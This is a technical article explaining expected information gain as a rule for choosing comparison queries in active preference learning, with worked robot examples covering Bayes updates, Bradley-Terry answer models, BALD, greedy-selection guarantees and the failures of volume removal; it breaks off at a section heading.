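# Expected information gain as a rule for choosing questions in preference learning, and where it fails with people

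## Learning what people want from comparisons

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that uses people's choices to estimate what they want. A system shows someone two options, such as two paths for a robot arm or two replies from a chatbot, and the person picks one. From a series of such picks, the system estimates a *reward function*, which scores options or behaviours by how much the person wants them. Each question is called a *query*. In *active* preference learning, the system uses the earlier answers to choose each query. A very common rule for choosing is *expected information gain*, which selects the query whose answer will, on average, remove the most uncertainty about what the person wants.

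The rule comes from statistics, where researchers use it to plan experiments. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, say it is the most commonly used objective in their field and typically performs best. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use the rule to pick which two motions a robot arm should show its user. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) uses it to choose questions for clinicians, who compare two patients' outcomes at a time so that a system can learn how they weigh different kinds of outcome.

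### Why ask for comparisons

It can be hard to write a reward function directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its reward must be a function of its sensor readings, and it is not clear how to express "nicely scrambled" in camera pixels and joint angles. A programmer could easily write a simpler formula that roughly captures the aim, but the robot will often find unwanted behaviour that scores well on it.

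A person can also teach a robot by demonstrating the task. But many robot arms have too many joints for an ordinary user to steer well, and even a skilled demonstration can misrepresent what the person wants. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, cite driving research in which people generally wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves. Merker and colleagues add that demonstrators may not attend to everything that matters to them. Someone teaching a robot to carry a knife across a cluttered kitchen may steer it carefully around the stove and lose track of how close it passes to people.

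Asking for a score out of ten avoids the steering, but Christiano and colleagues found that their raters gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Human inconsistency doesn't fully explain the advantage of comparisons. On simulated robot tasks, a reward model (a reward function estimated from data) worked much better when fitted to comparisons than to scores, even when a program supplied both without error. The researchers attributed this to the scale of the rewards, which varies a lot and makes raw scores hard to predict. On Atari games, neither format was consistently better.

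Comparisons are appealing because people only have to recognize the behavior they want. In the best example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips in sequence, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons of short video clips. The researchers answered the comparisons themselves in less than an hour, and nobody had to define a backflip in terms of torques and angles.

### Why answers are scarce

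Contractors in the same project took three to five seconds over an average query, which adds up over thousands of queries. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues put the labour for 5,000 answers on the Atari games at about $36 at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for the computing. Labour was therefore the larger expense even at that wage and with clips of only one or two seconds. Clinicians cost more and will need longer for each answer. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also describes preference labels for language models as expensive and slow to collect, and adds that some pairs of responses are worth more than others.

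Each answer also provides very little information. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues note that a choice between two options supplies at most one *bit*, the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss. The 900 answers behind the backflip therefore hold at most 900 bits, less than fits in a single text message. If a person never erred and every query split the remaining candidates exactly in half, ten answers would single out one reward function among 1,024. But people make mistakes, and a badly chosen query can yield almost no information. Human error is hard to fix, but the system has full control over which queries it asks.

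### One turn of the loop

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the procedure that most of this work shares. The system holds a *belief*, a probability distribution over the preferences the person might have. It chooses a query, gets an answer, updates the belief, and repeats. Finding the best sequence of queries in advance is computationally intractable in general, so the system picks the best single query each time, looking only one step ahead.

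After each answer, the algorithm uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every candidate set of preferences. It multiplies the probability before the answer (the *prior*) by the chance that a person with those preferences would have given that answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled probabilities are the *posterior*, which serves as the prior for the next query.

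Suppose a robot has to bring someone a mug of coffee and considers only two kinds of user: a cautious one, who wants it to keep well clear of people, and a hurried one, who mostly wants the coffee soon. It starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. It then shows the user two motions. Motion A is slow and swings wide of the user, while motion B is quick and passes close. Say a cautious user would pick A 88% of the time and a hurried user 27%. The user picks A.

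| Candidate | Prior | Chance of picking A | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Hurried | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The two products add up to 0.57, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. One answer has changed the robot's odds from even to about three to one.

Now suppose the robot had shown a motion A that was both quicker and further from the user than B. Under both candidates, the user would pick A with the same probability, say 88%. The two products are then equal, so the posterior stays at 0.5 and 0.5, and the robot has learned nothing while using up some of the user's patience.

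Working systems consider far more than two candidate reward functions. Merker and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the user, the height above the table and how upright the cup stays, and the system's belief covers every possible set of weights. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a neural network as the reward function, and the belief covers the network's parameters. The calculation is the same, but it uses a large sample of candidates instead of the two rows of the table.

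### The answer model

The 88% and 27% came from an *answer model*, the assumed formula for the probability of each answer given a person's preferences. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Write R(A) and R(B) for the rewards the person attaches to the two options. Then

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R(A) − R(B))))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. The number β is the *rationality coefficient*, which sets how reliably the person picks the option they value more. With β at 1, a person who values the two options equally picks A half the time. A reward difference of 1 in A's favour raises that to 73%, a difference of 2 to 88%, and a difference of 3 to 95%. In the coffee example, A's reward is 2 higher than B's for the cautious user and 1 lower for the hurried user. Elo ratings in chess use the same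 idea, with the gap between two ratings giving the chance that one player beats the other. Roboticists often call such a person *Boltzmann-rational*, because the same exponentials appear in the Boltzmann distribution in physics.

How much an answer changes the robot's belief depends on β, which represents how reliable the system assumes the user's choices are. With β at 0.2, the user's choice of A would have moved the robot's belief in "cautious" only from 50% to 57%. With β at 5, it would have gone to 99%. The choices alone can't separate β from the size of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Systems therefore have to fix one of the two by convention. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues leave β out of their basic formula, which amounts to setting it to 1.

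The model makes the strong assumption that people's errors depend only on the difference in reward. If the reward gap is the same, it predicts the same error rate for two blurry clips as for two clear ones, and for a person who is fresh as for one on their four-hundredth query. It also assumes that the error rate approaches zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this of their raters, so they added a constant 10% chance that any answer is random. Merker and colleagues were more concerned with attention, which the standard model leaves out. They give each feature its own rationality coefficient for each query, and set it to zero for features they expect the person to ignore.

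Answers also have to be independent of one another, given the person's preferences, for the system to multiply in one factor per answer. If the coffee robot repeats its query word for word and gets "A" again, its belief in "cautious" rises from 77% to 91%. But a person who remembers their first reply will probably just repeat it, and then the second answer adds no information and the extra confidence is unjustified.

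Finally, preferences must stay fixed, so that the same reward function underlies every answer. This doesn't hold for someone who works out what they want while answering. All of these assumptions are defensible as a first approximation, but people answering product surveys or moral dilemmas can depart from every one of them.

### Entropy, and where the rule came from

To prefer one query over another, the system needs a measure of how uncertain its belief is. The usual measure is *entropy*, which Claude Shannon introduced in the 1940s as part of his theory of communication. For something with two possible outcomes, of probability p and 1 − p, the entropy in bits is

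H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two outcomes can have. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because the next toss is still uncertain but heads is usually the right guess. A coin with two heads always lands heads, so its entropy is zero.

The coffee robot starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about its user. If the user picks A, the entropy of the robot's belief falls to 0.78 bits, and if the user picks B, it falls to 0.58 bits. The query's expected information gain is the average of the two reductions, weighted by how likely each answer is, which comes to 0.30 bits. The answer could in principle have provided a whole bit, but it provides less than a third of that on average because either kind of user sometimes picks the "wrong" motion.

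A single answer can leave the robot less certain than before. Suppose it is already 90% sure that its user is cautious, and the user then picks the quick, close motion. The robot's belief drops to 59%, and the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 0.97. Such an answer is still useful because it corrects the robot's overconfidence. The expected entropy, which is the average over the possible answers, cannot go up.

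Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, took the first step from Shannon's measure to a rule for choosing what to ask. He proposed judging an experiment by how much information it is expected to add to what the experimenter already knows, expressed as a prior. He had in mind experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", whereas the method now helps robots make decisions, such as how to carry coffee. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, partly connected the two aims. He argued that scientists seldom have a clear idea of what their results will be worth, and showed that seeking information is a special case of maximising expected utility, given a suitable set of decisions and a reasonable constraint on how to value them.

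David MacKay brought the idea to machine learning in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), a paper on how a learning program should choose its own data. He derived three criteria, depending on what the program is meant to learn about. All three assume that the truth is among the candidates, which he warned "may prove to be their main weakness". In the coffee example, if the user's real concern is the laptop on the table, neither "cautious" nor "hurried" describes them, but the robot will keep asking and will probably grow confident in one or the other. Three decades later, Rainforth and colleagues list the same dependence on the model among the method's shortfalls, and say that cruder rules of thumb can work better when nobody can build an accurate model.

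It also matters what the system seeks information about. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021), in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning*, revive one of MacKay's alternatives, which seeks information about the predictions the system will later have to make. They argue that the standard rule can choose questions about unusual cases that reveal a lot about the model's parameters but very little about anything the system will be used for.

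Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) brought the rule to preference learning in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. They treated "does this person prefer the first item to the second?" as a yes-or-no classification of the pair, which let them apply the method they had built for classifiers. They also rewrote the calculation in terms of uncertainty in the answer, which is far easier to compute than uncertainty in the preferences. They modeled answers with the probit, an S-shaped curve very like the logistic one. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because it selects the query on which the predictions of the candidates in the belief disagree most.

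Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) chooses questions by expected information gain. It selects comparisons whose answer the system as a whole cannot predict, even though each candidate model of the person's preferences predicts it confidently. The simpler rule of asking wherever the answer is least predictable tends to select pairs that every candidate values about equally, where the answer is random and reveals nothing about which candidate is right.

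## Computing expected information gain for a noisy yes-or-no answer

There are two ways to write expected information gain: in terms of the belief, or in terms of the answer, as Houlsby and colleagues did. They always give the same number. Let θ stand for the person's preferences and y for their answer to a query. The definition in terms of the belief is

gain = H(θ) − H(θ | y)

where H(θ) is the entropy of the belief before the answer and H(θ | y) is its average entropy afterwards, over the possible answers.

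The other form comes from adding up the uncertainty about preferences and answer together. An observer could learn the preferences first and then the answer, or the answer first and then the preferences. The total is the same in either order:

H(θ) + H(y | θ) = H(y) + H(θ | y)

Moving one term across on each side gives

H(θ) − H(θ | y) = H(y) − H(y | θ)

On the right, H(y) is the entropy of the answer as the system predicts it. H(y | θ) is the entropy the answer would still have, on average, for someone who already knew the person's preferences. Both sides equal the *mutual information* between the answer and the preferences, and many papers use that name.

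The coffee robot example provides a check. The robot assigns a probability of 0.57 to its user picking A, and the entropy of that prediction is 0.98 bits. The entropy of a cautious user's choice is 0.53 bits and that of a hurried user's is 0.84, for an average of 0.68. Subtracting this average from 0.98 gives 0.30 bits, the same as before.

Bıyık and colleagues, in *Asking Easy Questions*, interpret the first term on the right as the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the second as the person's own uncertainty when answering. This interpretation is helpful, but the second term measures only how random the choice is under the answer model, and a person can find a question hard for reasons the model leaves out.

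The first form is awkward to compute because it requires the entropy of a belief over possibly many continuous weights, and a new belief for each possible answer to each query. A robot with 1,000 stored motions can form 499,500 pairs, so it would have to compute 999,000 hypothetical posteriors before asking anything. The second form requires only probabilities of "yes" (here, of picking A). The robot can use its current belief for every pair, and the entropy of a two-way answer is a one-line formula no matter how many weights the reward function has.

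### What different queries are worth

Suppose the person belongs to one of two equally likely types. The value of a query depends on how often each type would answer "yes":

| P(yes), type 1 | P(yes), type 2 | Entropy of predicted answer | Average entropy, type known | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
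| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the system considers both answers equally likely, so a rule based only on how unpredictable the answer is would rate the queries equally. Yet the 0.95/0.05 query provides about 25 times as much expected information as the 0.6/0.4 query, and the 0.5/0.5 query provides none. Volume removal, an older rule from robotics, has the same weakness. The last query is easy to answer but useless, since both types agree.

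Near-ties, where the person values the two options almost equally, yield very little information. When the answer probabilities are near one half, the gain is roughly 2.9 times the squared distance from one half. Halving the distance therefore cuts the gain to a quarter, and a query with answer probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 yields only 0.007 bits.

To see how human error affects the gain, suppose that half of the belief lies on candidates who prefer A and half on candidates who prefer B, and that each candidate picks the option they like less with probability e. Both answers are then equally likely, so H(y) is 1 bit. If we knew the person's preferences, we would be unsure only about whether they will err. That uncertainty is the *binary entropy* h(e), the earlier formula for two outcomes with e as the probability, so the gain is 1 − h(e).

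| Error rate e | h(e) | Gain in bits | Answers needed for 10 bits, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 84 |

Someone who never erred would need to give only ten answers, but someone who gets one answer in ten wrong would need to give almost twice as many. The increase is this large because any answer could be wrong, so the system has to discount all of them.

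The formula also limits how much information a query can be expected to yield when a system allows for careless answers. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of their raters' answers were random. A random answer is wrong half the time, so under that assumption e cannot fall below 0.05 and no query can be expected to yield more than 0.71 bits.

A lopsided question that people find clear can be a better choice than an evenly split one that they find confusing. If 90% of the belief lies on candidates who would say "yes" and nobody errs, the gain is h(0.9), or 0.47 bits, which is more than an evenly split question gives with an error rate of 0.2.

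### Estimating the gain from samples

In a working system the belief covers infinitely many possible weights, and the averages in the formula become integrals with no neat solution. The method in *Asking Easy Questions* replaces them with averages over samples:

1. Draw M candidate reward functions from the current belief, so that more probable candidates turn up more often.
2. Take one query and use the answer model to compute each candidate's probability of "yes", p₁ to p_M.
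3. Average these probabilities to get p̄, the system's own prediction.
4. Subtract the average of h(p₁) to h(p_M) from h(p̄). The result is the estimated gain.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every query under consideration, and ask the one with the highest estimate.

With four samples whose probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the mean p̄ is 0.55. Its entropy is 0.99 bits, and the four separate entropies average 0.70 bits, so the estimated gain is the difference, 0.29 bits. The system draws new samples after each answer.

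This requires a modest amount of computation. With 100 samples and 1,000 motions, the system computes 100,000 rewards, one for each motion under each sample. Each pair then needs only subtractions and the logistic function applied to the results.

The estimate is slightly too low on average, because the entropy curve bends downwards and noise in p̄ therefore lowers its average entropy. The shortfall is at most about 0.7/M bits for M independent samples, or 0.007 bits for 100. This hardly matters early in a session, when good queries yield half a bit, but it matters more later, when the remaining queries yield very little. Choosing the highest of half a million estimates also favours queries whose estimates happen to be too high.

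With a yes-or-no answer, the system can add up both possibilities. When the outcome is a continuous measurement, the designer has to simulate outcomes and then run a second round of sampling for each one to find how probable it was overall. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) note in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* that designers often have to use this *nested* sampling, which gives biased and noisy results.

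A system can sometimes skip the entropy calculation. Canal, Massimino and colleagues, in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, represent a person as a point in the same space as the items on offer, and assume that people tend to choose the nearer of two items. Each query cuts the space in two, midway between its items. If the cut passes through the mean of the system's belief about where the person is, the gain has a nearly tight lower bound that rises with the spread of the belief across the cut. The system can therefore look for a cut through the mean that is perpendicular to the direction in which the belief is most spread out. Once it has estimated the mean and covariance for the round, it can score each pair in about d² operations, where d is the number of dimensions. In simulated searches of 40 queries through a collection of food items, this shortcut performed about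 as well as the full calculation, even when the simulated people's errors followed a different formula from the one the system assumed.

### Gaussian processes and ensembles

A weighted sum of features can't represent a preference for medium speed, because its reward is always highest at one extreme or the other. A *Gaussian process* can represent this preference, using a belief over whole functions in which the rewards of any set of options follow a joint bell curve. Sampling from it takes more computation, because it needs many fresh draws for each motion, whereas one draw of the weights in a weighted sum fixes the reward of every motion.

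Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, replaced the sampling with a formula. For any one query, all that matters is the reward difference between the two options, and the belief about it comes down to a mean m and a variance v. The answer model is the probit, in which bell-shaped noise with variance s² blurs the difference before the person chooses. The two terms of the gain are then

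H(y) = h(Φ(m / √(s² + v)))

H(y | θ) ≈ √(c / (c + 2v)) × exp(−m² / (c + 2v)), with c = π × ln 2 × s²

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. The first line is exact if the belief is Gaussian. The second uses a trick from Houlsby and colleagues. Plotted against the reward difference, the entropy of a probit answer is itself almost a bell curve, and averaging one bell curve over another is easy. The two curves never differ by more than about 0.003 bits.

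The paper's formula seems to contain an error. Its first term uses a noise variance of 2σ², which matches the answer model, but its second term uses σ². When m is zero and v equals s², the exact gain is 0.28 bits. The formula above also gives 0.28, while the paper's gives 0.41. The error always overstates how informative a query is, and it could change which query ranks highest.

A less visible error comes from approximating the belief, which is no longer exactly Gaussian after even one probit answer. The *Laplace approximation* fits a Gaussian centered on the most probable reward function and matches the belief's curvature there. *Expectation propagation* adjusts the fit answer by answer, and is more accurate but slower. Bıyık and colleagues chose Laplace for its speed. Computation also slows as data accumulate, because N answered comparisons involve 2N options and require inverting a 2N-by-2N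 matrix, and that work grows with the cube of N. The plain method is practical for 50 answers from one user, but not for a dataset of 50,000.

For neural networks, a common substitute is an *ensemble*, several networks that start from different random settings and train on the same answers or on random subsets of them. The system treats the networks as samples from its belief and applies the five steps above. This multiplies the compute needed for training and prediction by the number of networks, so ensembles are usually small.

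Small ensembles give poor estimates. If a query splits the belief exactly in half and everyone answers it without error, its true gain is 1 bit. With five independent samples, the estimate averages 0.83 bits, and one time in sixteen all five fall on the same side and the estimate is zero. A worse problem is that the members of a real ensemble aren't independent draws from the belief. Networks with the same design and the same data tend to make similar predictions about unfamiliar options. They can agree even on options the data doesn't cover, and the system will then skip the queries it most needs to ask. Even a small ensemble takes a lot of compute when the reward models are very large, so researchers who train language models have tried other estimates.

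### Why researchers choose this rule

The main attraction of expected information gain is the subtracted term, which removes the randomness that would remain in people's answers whatever the system asked. The rule also needs only a belief and an answer model from the designer. The obvious alternative is the *value of information*, the expected improvement in the final decision from asking a query. To compute it, the designer has to list the decisions the system might face and say how bad each mistake would be, and a household robot's designer rarely has such a list.

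Information gain also does not depend on how the designer writes the preferences down. If the designer switches from metres to centimetres, the weight on distance shrinks a hundredfold. A rule that minimised the total variance of the weights would then put far less emphasis on distance and might choose different queries. The information gain of every query stays the same, provided the designer converts the prior along with the units, because the weights enter the second form only through the probabilities of "yes". A prior that is flat over a weight and a prior that is flat over its logarithm are different beliefs, and they can lead to different queries.

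Finally, there is Bernardo's argument from 1979, which connects information to utility through the scoring of forecasts. Imagine that the system must announce a probability for every candidate, and then receives a score equal to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. This *logarithmic score* is "proper", which means that a forecaster expects to do best by announcing its real belief. Abdulsamad and colleagues show the step from there to the rule. Before the query, the best forecast is the prior. After the answer, it is the posterior. The expected improvement in score is therefore

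average of [log₂ P(θ | y) − log₂ P(θ)]

which is the expected information gain. The coffee robot begins with a score of −1, whichever type its user is. After the query it can expect a score of −0.70 on average, an improvement of 0.30. So for a system whose only job is to forecast the person's preferences, and which earns the logarithmic score for it, maximising information gain and maximising expected utility are the same thing.

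The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the truth, so it treats all wrong candidates alike. If that probability is the same, mistaking a cautious user for a slightly less cautious one gets the same score as mistaking them for a reckless one. Low entropy also doesn't ensure a small error. Canal and colleagues point out that it guarantees a belief with a small volume, which is necessary for a small average error but not sufficient. A long, thin belief can have very little volume and still leave one important weight almost unknown.

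Bernardo's justification also assumes that the answer model is right. According to Abdulsamad and colleagues, the rule is particularly fragile when the model is wrong, because the model enters the calculation twice. It determines both the inference drawn from each answer and the predicted probability of that answer. The system may then favour queries that are informative under the model but not in practice.

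Their remedy treats the choice of query as a game against an opponent who can distort the model by up to a fixed amount. The best defence is a more conservative version of the information gain, together with a more conservative form of Bayes' rule that raises the probability of each answer to a power α between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, the coffee robot's belief in "cautious" would rise from 50% to 64% after the first answer, compared with 77% under the ordinary rule. The designer has to choose α in advance by judging how far to trust the model. This precaution is sensible, but it mostly makes the system learn more slowly from every answer, and it doesn't identify which assumption about people is wrong.

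### Is it safe to look only one query ahead?

All of this concerns a single query, but systems ask many, and they choose them *greedily*, one at a time. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues claimed a limit on how far a greedy system can fall behind one that plans perfectly. Their theorem states that greedy queries are at least 1 − ε times as informative as the best possible sequence, after log(1/ε) times as many queries. For an equal number of queries, this guarantees at least 63% of the best possible information.

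The proof relies on *submodularity*, a form of diminishing returns. A quantity is submodular if adding an item to a small set increases it at least as much as adding the same item to a larger set that contains the small one. For example, the area covered by a group of sensors is submodular because a new sensor overlaps more with twenty others than with two. If a submodular quantity never falls as the set grows, a classic result guarantees that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value for a set of the same size. The information in a set of answers is submodular as long as the answers are independent given the person's preferences.

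This result applies only to a fixed set of questions, such as a questionnaire written in full before the first answer arrives. An active learner chooses its fifth query in light of four actual answers, so its plan is a branching tree and the theorem doesn't apply. In *Adaptive Submodularity*, Golovin and Krause (2010) identified a stronger property that covers trees, which is that the expected benefit of a query never rises as answers come in, whatever those answers are. If this holds and the expected benefit is never negative, greedy choice again achieves 63% of the best plan's value. They also proved that without the stronger property, some problems of this type have no efficient algorithm that comes close to the best plan, under standard assumptions about computational complexity.

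Information gain lacks the stronger property, as the coffee robot example shows. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that its user is cautious and has two different queries, each with the same answer probabilities as before (88% and 27%). Each query is worth 0.12 bits if asked first. If the user gives the expected answer to the first query (probability 82%), the value of the second falls to 0.05 bits. If the user gives the surprising answer, the robot becomes much less confident, and the value of the second query rises to 0.29 bits. The second query's average value drops to 0.09 bits, so ordinary diminishing returns hold. But the adaptive guarantee requires diminishing returns after every possible answer, and they fail after the surprising one.

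Several of the same researchers soon dropped the claim. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, state that information gain has no theoretical guarantees because it is "only submodular, but not adaptive submodular". Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, cite that paper and say that no guarantee is known. The 2019 theorem is therefore not a good reason to trust information gain in an adaptive system.

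A missing guarantee doesn't prove that greedy choice goes badly. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, constructed a case in which it does. Their example is abstract, but it translates into a survey. A person has one of 1,024 equally likely tastes and answers by pressing one of two unmarked buttons. The system doesn't know which button means "yes". It can ask three kinds of query:

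- A button check, such as "is a kilometre longer than a metre?", which reveals what the buttons mean and nothing about taste.
- Ten halving queries, which together identify the taste, but only if the system knows what the buttons mean.
- Slow queries, such as "is your taste number 417?", which the person answers aloud.

The best plan is to check the buttons and then ask the ten halving queries, eleven in all. A system that greedily maximizes information gain about taste never finds this plan. The button check gains zero bits, and so does each halving query, because an unreadable press is equally likely under every taste. A slow query gains 0.01 bits, so the system keeps asking slow queries and needs about 512 on average. Choosing queries greedily by value of information fails in the same way, because the button check and the halving queries are valuable only together and the system looks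 only one step ahead.

If the system instead measured information about taste and buttons together, the button check would yield a full bit and the greedy system would finish in eleven queries. But measuring information about too much can also add queries. Golovin and colleagues give a second example, in which there are, say, 1,000 types of person, the only available queries are of the form "are you type k?", and the system needs to know only whether the person is type 1,000. One query would settle this, but a system that seeks information about all the types rates every query equally and may ask about 500 before it finds out. Designers therefore have to decide what the gain should be about, since a choice that is too narrow or too broad can add many queries.

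The button example leaves the question open for the standard answer model, because it depends on a hidden fact (the meaning of the buttons) that links all the answers, and the standard model assumes that answers are independent given the preferences. But real people's answers could plausibly be linked in this way. Someone may misread the instructions or always look at the price first, and a single question that revealed this would make all their other answers more useful. A greedy system that seeks information only about preferences would not count that benefit when choosing what to ask.

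Some partial guarantees are known. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that greedily maximizing information gain is close to optimal for some problems with noisy answers, if the noise leaves the outcomes sufficiently distinguishable. When that condition fails, the greedy rule does not select informative tests in some cases. Canal and colleagues bound the expected number of comparisons needed to shrink the belief to a given size, for queries that cut the belief evenly and across its widest direction. Their bound requires every query to be reasonably free of noise, which excludes near-ties.

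Another option is to change the quantity the system maximises. Golovin and colleagues draw a line between every two candidates that call for different conclusions and weight it by the product of their probabilities. Ruling out either candidate cuts the line, and the system chooses the query expected to cut the most weight. In the survey, the button check immediately cuts about three quarters of the weight, so a greedy system asks it early. This measure is adaptive submodular, and the expected number of queries stays within a logarithmic factor of the best plan's. Noise complicates this method too, because some lines can survive even after the system has run every test, as *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out. Golovin and colleagues deal with this by aiming only for the decision the system would reach with all the answers.

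They also compared the rules on a task close to preference learning. Simulated people chose one lottery from each pair, with some errors, and the system had to work out which of four economic theories described their choices. Greedy information gain beat random selection. Asking the question with the least predictable answer did significantly worse than random, and so did greedy value of information. A fast version of the line-cutting method clearly beat information gain when the system knew the exact parameters of each theory. When the parameters were uncertain, as they would be with real people, information gain was marginally better.

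## Robots that ask which of two motions is better

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues describe a household robot that picks up plates from a kitchen table and has to learn how fast its user wants it to reach for them. It starts by assigning equal probability to every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. A robot that tries to cut this range in half might ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Either answer would rule out half of the speeds if people never made mistakes, but the two motions look the same, so a real person can only guess.

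The paper is probably the best case for using expected information gain with people. The rule avoids hard queries without a separate penalty for difficulty, and the researchers checked with real users that its queries were easier.

### Volume removal and identical motions

The rule that leads to 4.9 against 5.1 is *volume removal*. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues used it in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017) to learn how people want a car to drive. Volume removal uses the products in Bayes' rule before the system rescales them. When the coffee robot's user picked motion A, the two products were 0.44 and 0.13, which add up to 0.57. The probabilities added up to 1 before the answer, so the answer removed 0.43. Volume removal selects the query with the largest expected removal.

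Two identical motions are an optimal query under this rule. To prove this, let p be the system's probability that the user picks A, averaged over its belief.

1. If the user picks A, the products add up to p, so the answer removes 1 − p. If the user picks B, it removes p.
2. The first outcome has probability p and the second 1 − p, so the expected removal is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, or 2p(1 − p).
3. This is largest when p is 0.5, where it equals 0.5. No query can score higher.
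4. Now let A and B be the same motion. Every candidate values them equally and picks each half the time, so p is 0.5 and the query gets the top score.

The coffee robot's original query scores 0.49, so a robot that followed volume removal exactly would show its user the same motion twice instead.

The volume removal rule goes wrong because it counts the user's randomness as progress. An answer about two identical motions halves every candidate's probability, and rescaling then doubles it again. People must never err for the removed volume to consist entirely of candidates that the answer has ruled out.

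(The printed proof contains a slip. It squares each candidate's answer probability before averaging, whereas the rule squares the average. The theorem survives, but the printed expression would give a score of zero to an evenly split query that everyone finds clear. The paper itself states, correctly, that volume removal rates such a query as highly as an identical pair.)

Volume removal had nevertheless worked in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to imperfect optimisation, because the search for the query that scored highest on volume removal usually got stuck at a more useful one. Volume removal also came with a guarantee that greedy selection removes nearly as much volume as possible. In their 2020 journal paper, Bıyık and colleagues point out that this guarantee implies little about learning, since it concerns the probabilities before rescaling.

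A question comparing two identical motions has an information gain of zero, the lowest possible, because the user's choice would be just as random if the system already knew their preferences.

In the plate example, suppose a motion's reward falls by 1 for every metre per second of difference between its speed and the user's ideal speed, and the rationality coefficient is 1.

| Query | Expected volume removed | Expected information gain |
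|---|---|---|
| The same speed twice | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 0.50 | 0.007 bits |
| 2 or 8 m/s | 0.50 | 0.76 bits |

All three queries split the belief evenly, so volume removal scores them equally. Yet someone whose ideal is 3 metres per second would pick 4.9 over 5.1 only 55% of the time, and 2 over 8 about 98% of the time. A user whose ideal is exactly 5 would have no preference between 2 and 8, but expected information gain averages over all possible users, and most of them would have a clear favourite.

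### Tests with simulated and real users

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks. One was an abstract control problem. In Driver, a car shares a road with another car, and the reward depends on its lane position, speed, heading and distance from the other car. In Tosser, a robot throws an object towards baskets, and people can care about how far it flies, how high it goes, how often it flips and how close to a basket it lands. In the fourth task, a Fetch robot, a commercial one-armed robot, reaches past an obstacle towards a goal.

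For each task they drew 100 random sets of weights as simulated users, and used each rule to choose from 500,000 randomly generated pairs of motions. They measured learning by the angle between the true weights and the weights in the robot's belief. The robot learned faster with information gain on all four tasks. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes with this rule, especially in the early queries, when a wrong answer can move the robot's belief away from the true weights.

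Fifteen people then took part in Driver and Tosser, and twelve worked with a physical Fetch robot. In each experiment, participants answered 30 queries, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. After every query, they rated how easy the choice was and said whether they could tell the motions apart. At the end of Driver and Tosser, they also compared two final motions, each the best according to the reward function learned with one of the rules.

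| Result for information gain | Driver | Tosser | Fetch robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier queries | Yes (p < 0.005) | Yes (p < 0.005) | Yes (p < 0.005) |
| Fewer indistinguishable pairs | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes (p < 0.005) | No significant difference |
| Users preferred the final motion | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not tested |

The last row matters most, because it concerns what the robot ends up doing. Still, volume removal is a weak baseline for judging how easy questions are to answer, because it can rate a pair of identical motions as a perfect query. The user study did not compare information gain with random selection, and in the simulations information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random queries did. The researchers also had participants rank the features before starting, to encourage consistent answers. This precaution is reasonable, but it makes people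 behave more like the answer model than they would at home.

The main limitation, which Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge, is that the rule works only as well as its model of how people answer. The model predicts that two motions with very different rewards will be easy to compare, but people can still find the comparison hard if the motions differ in speed, height and path all at once. Product surveys face the same kind of error. The user study shows that the model predicts ease well enough for the rule to beat volume removal on three tasks with a handful of features each.

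### Starting from a demonstration

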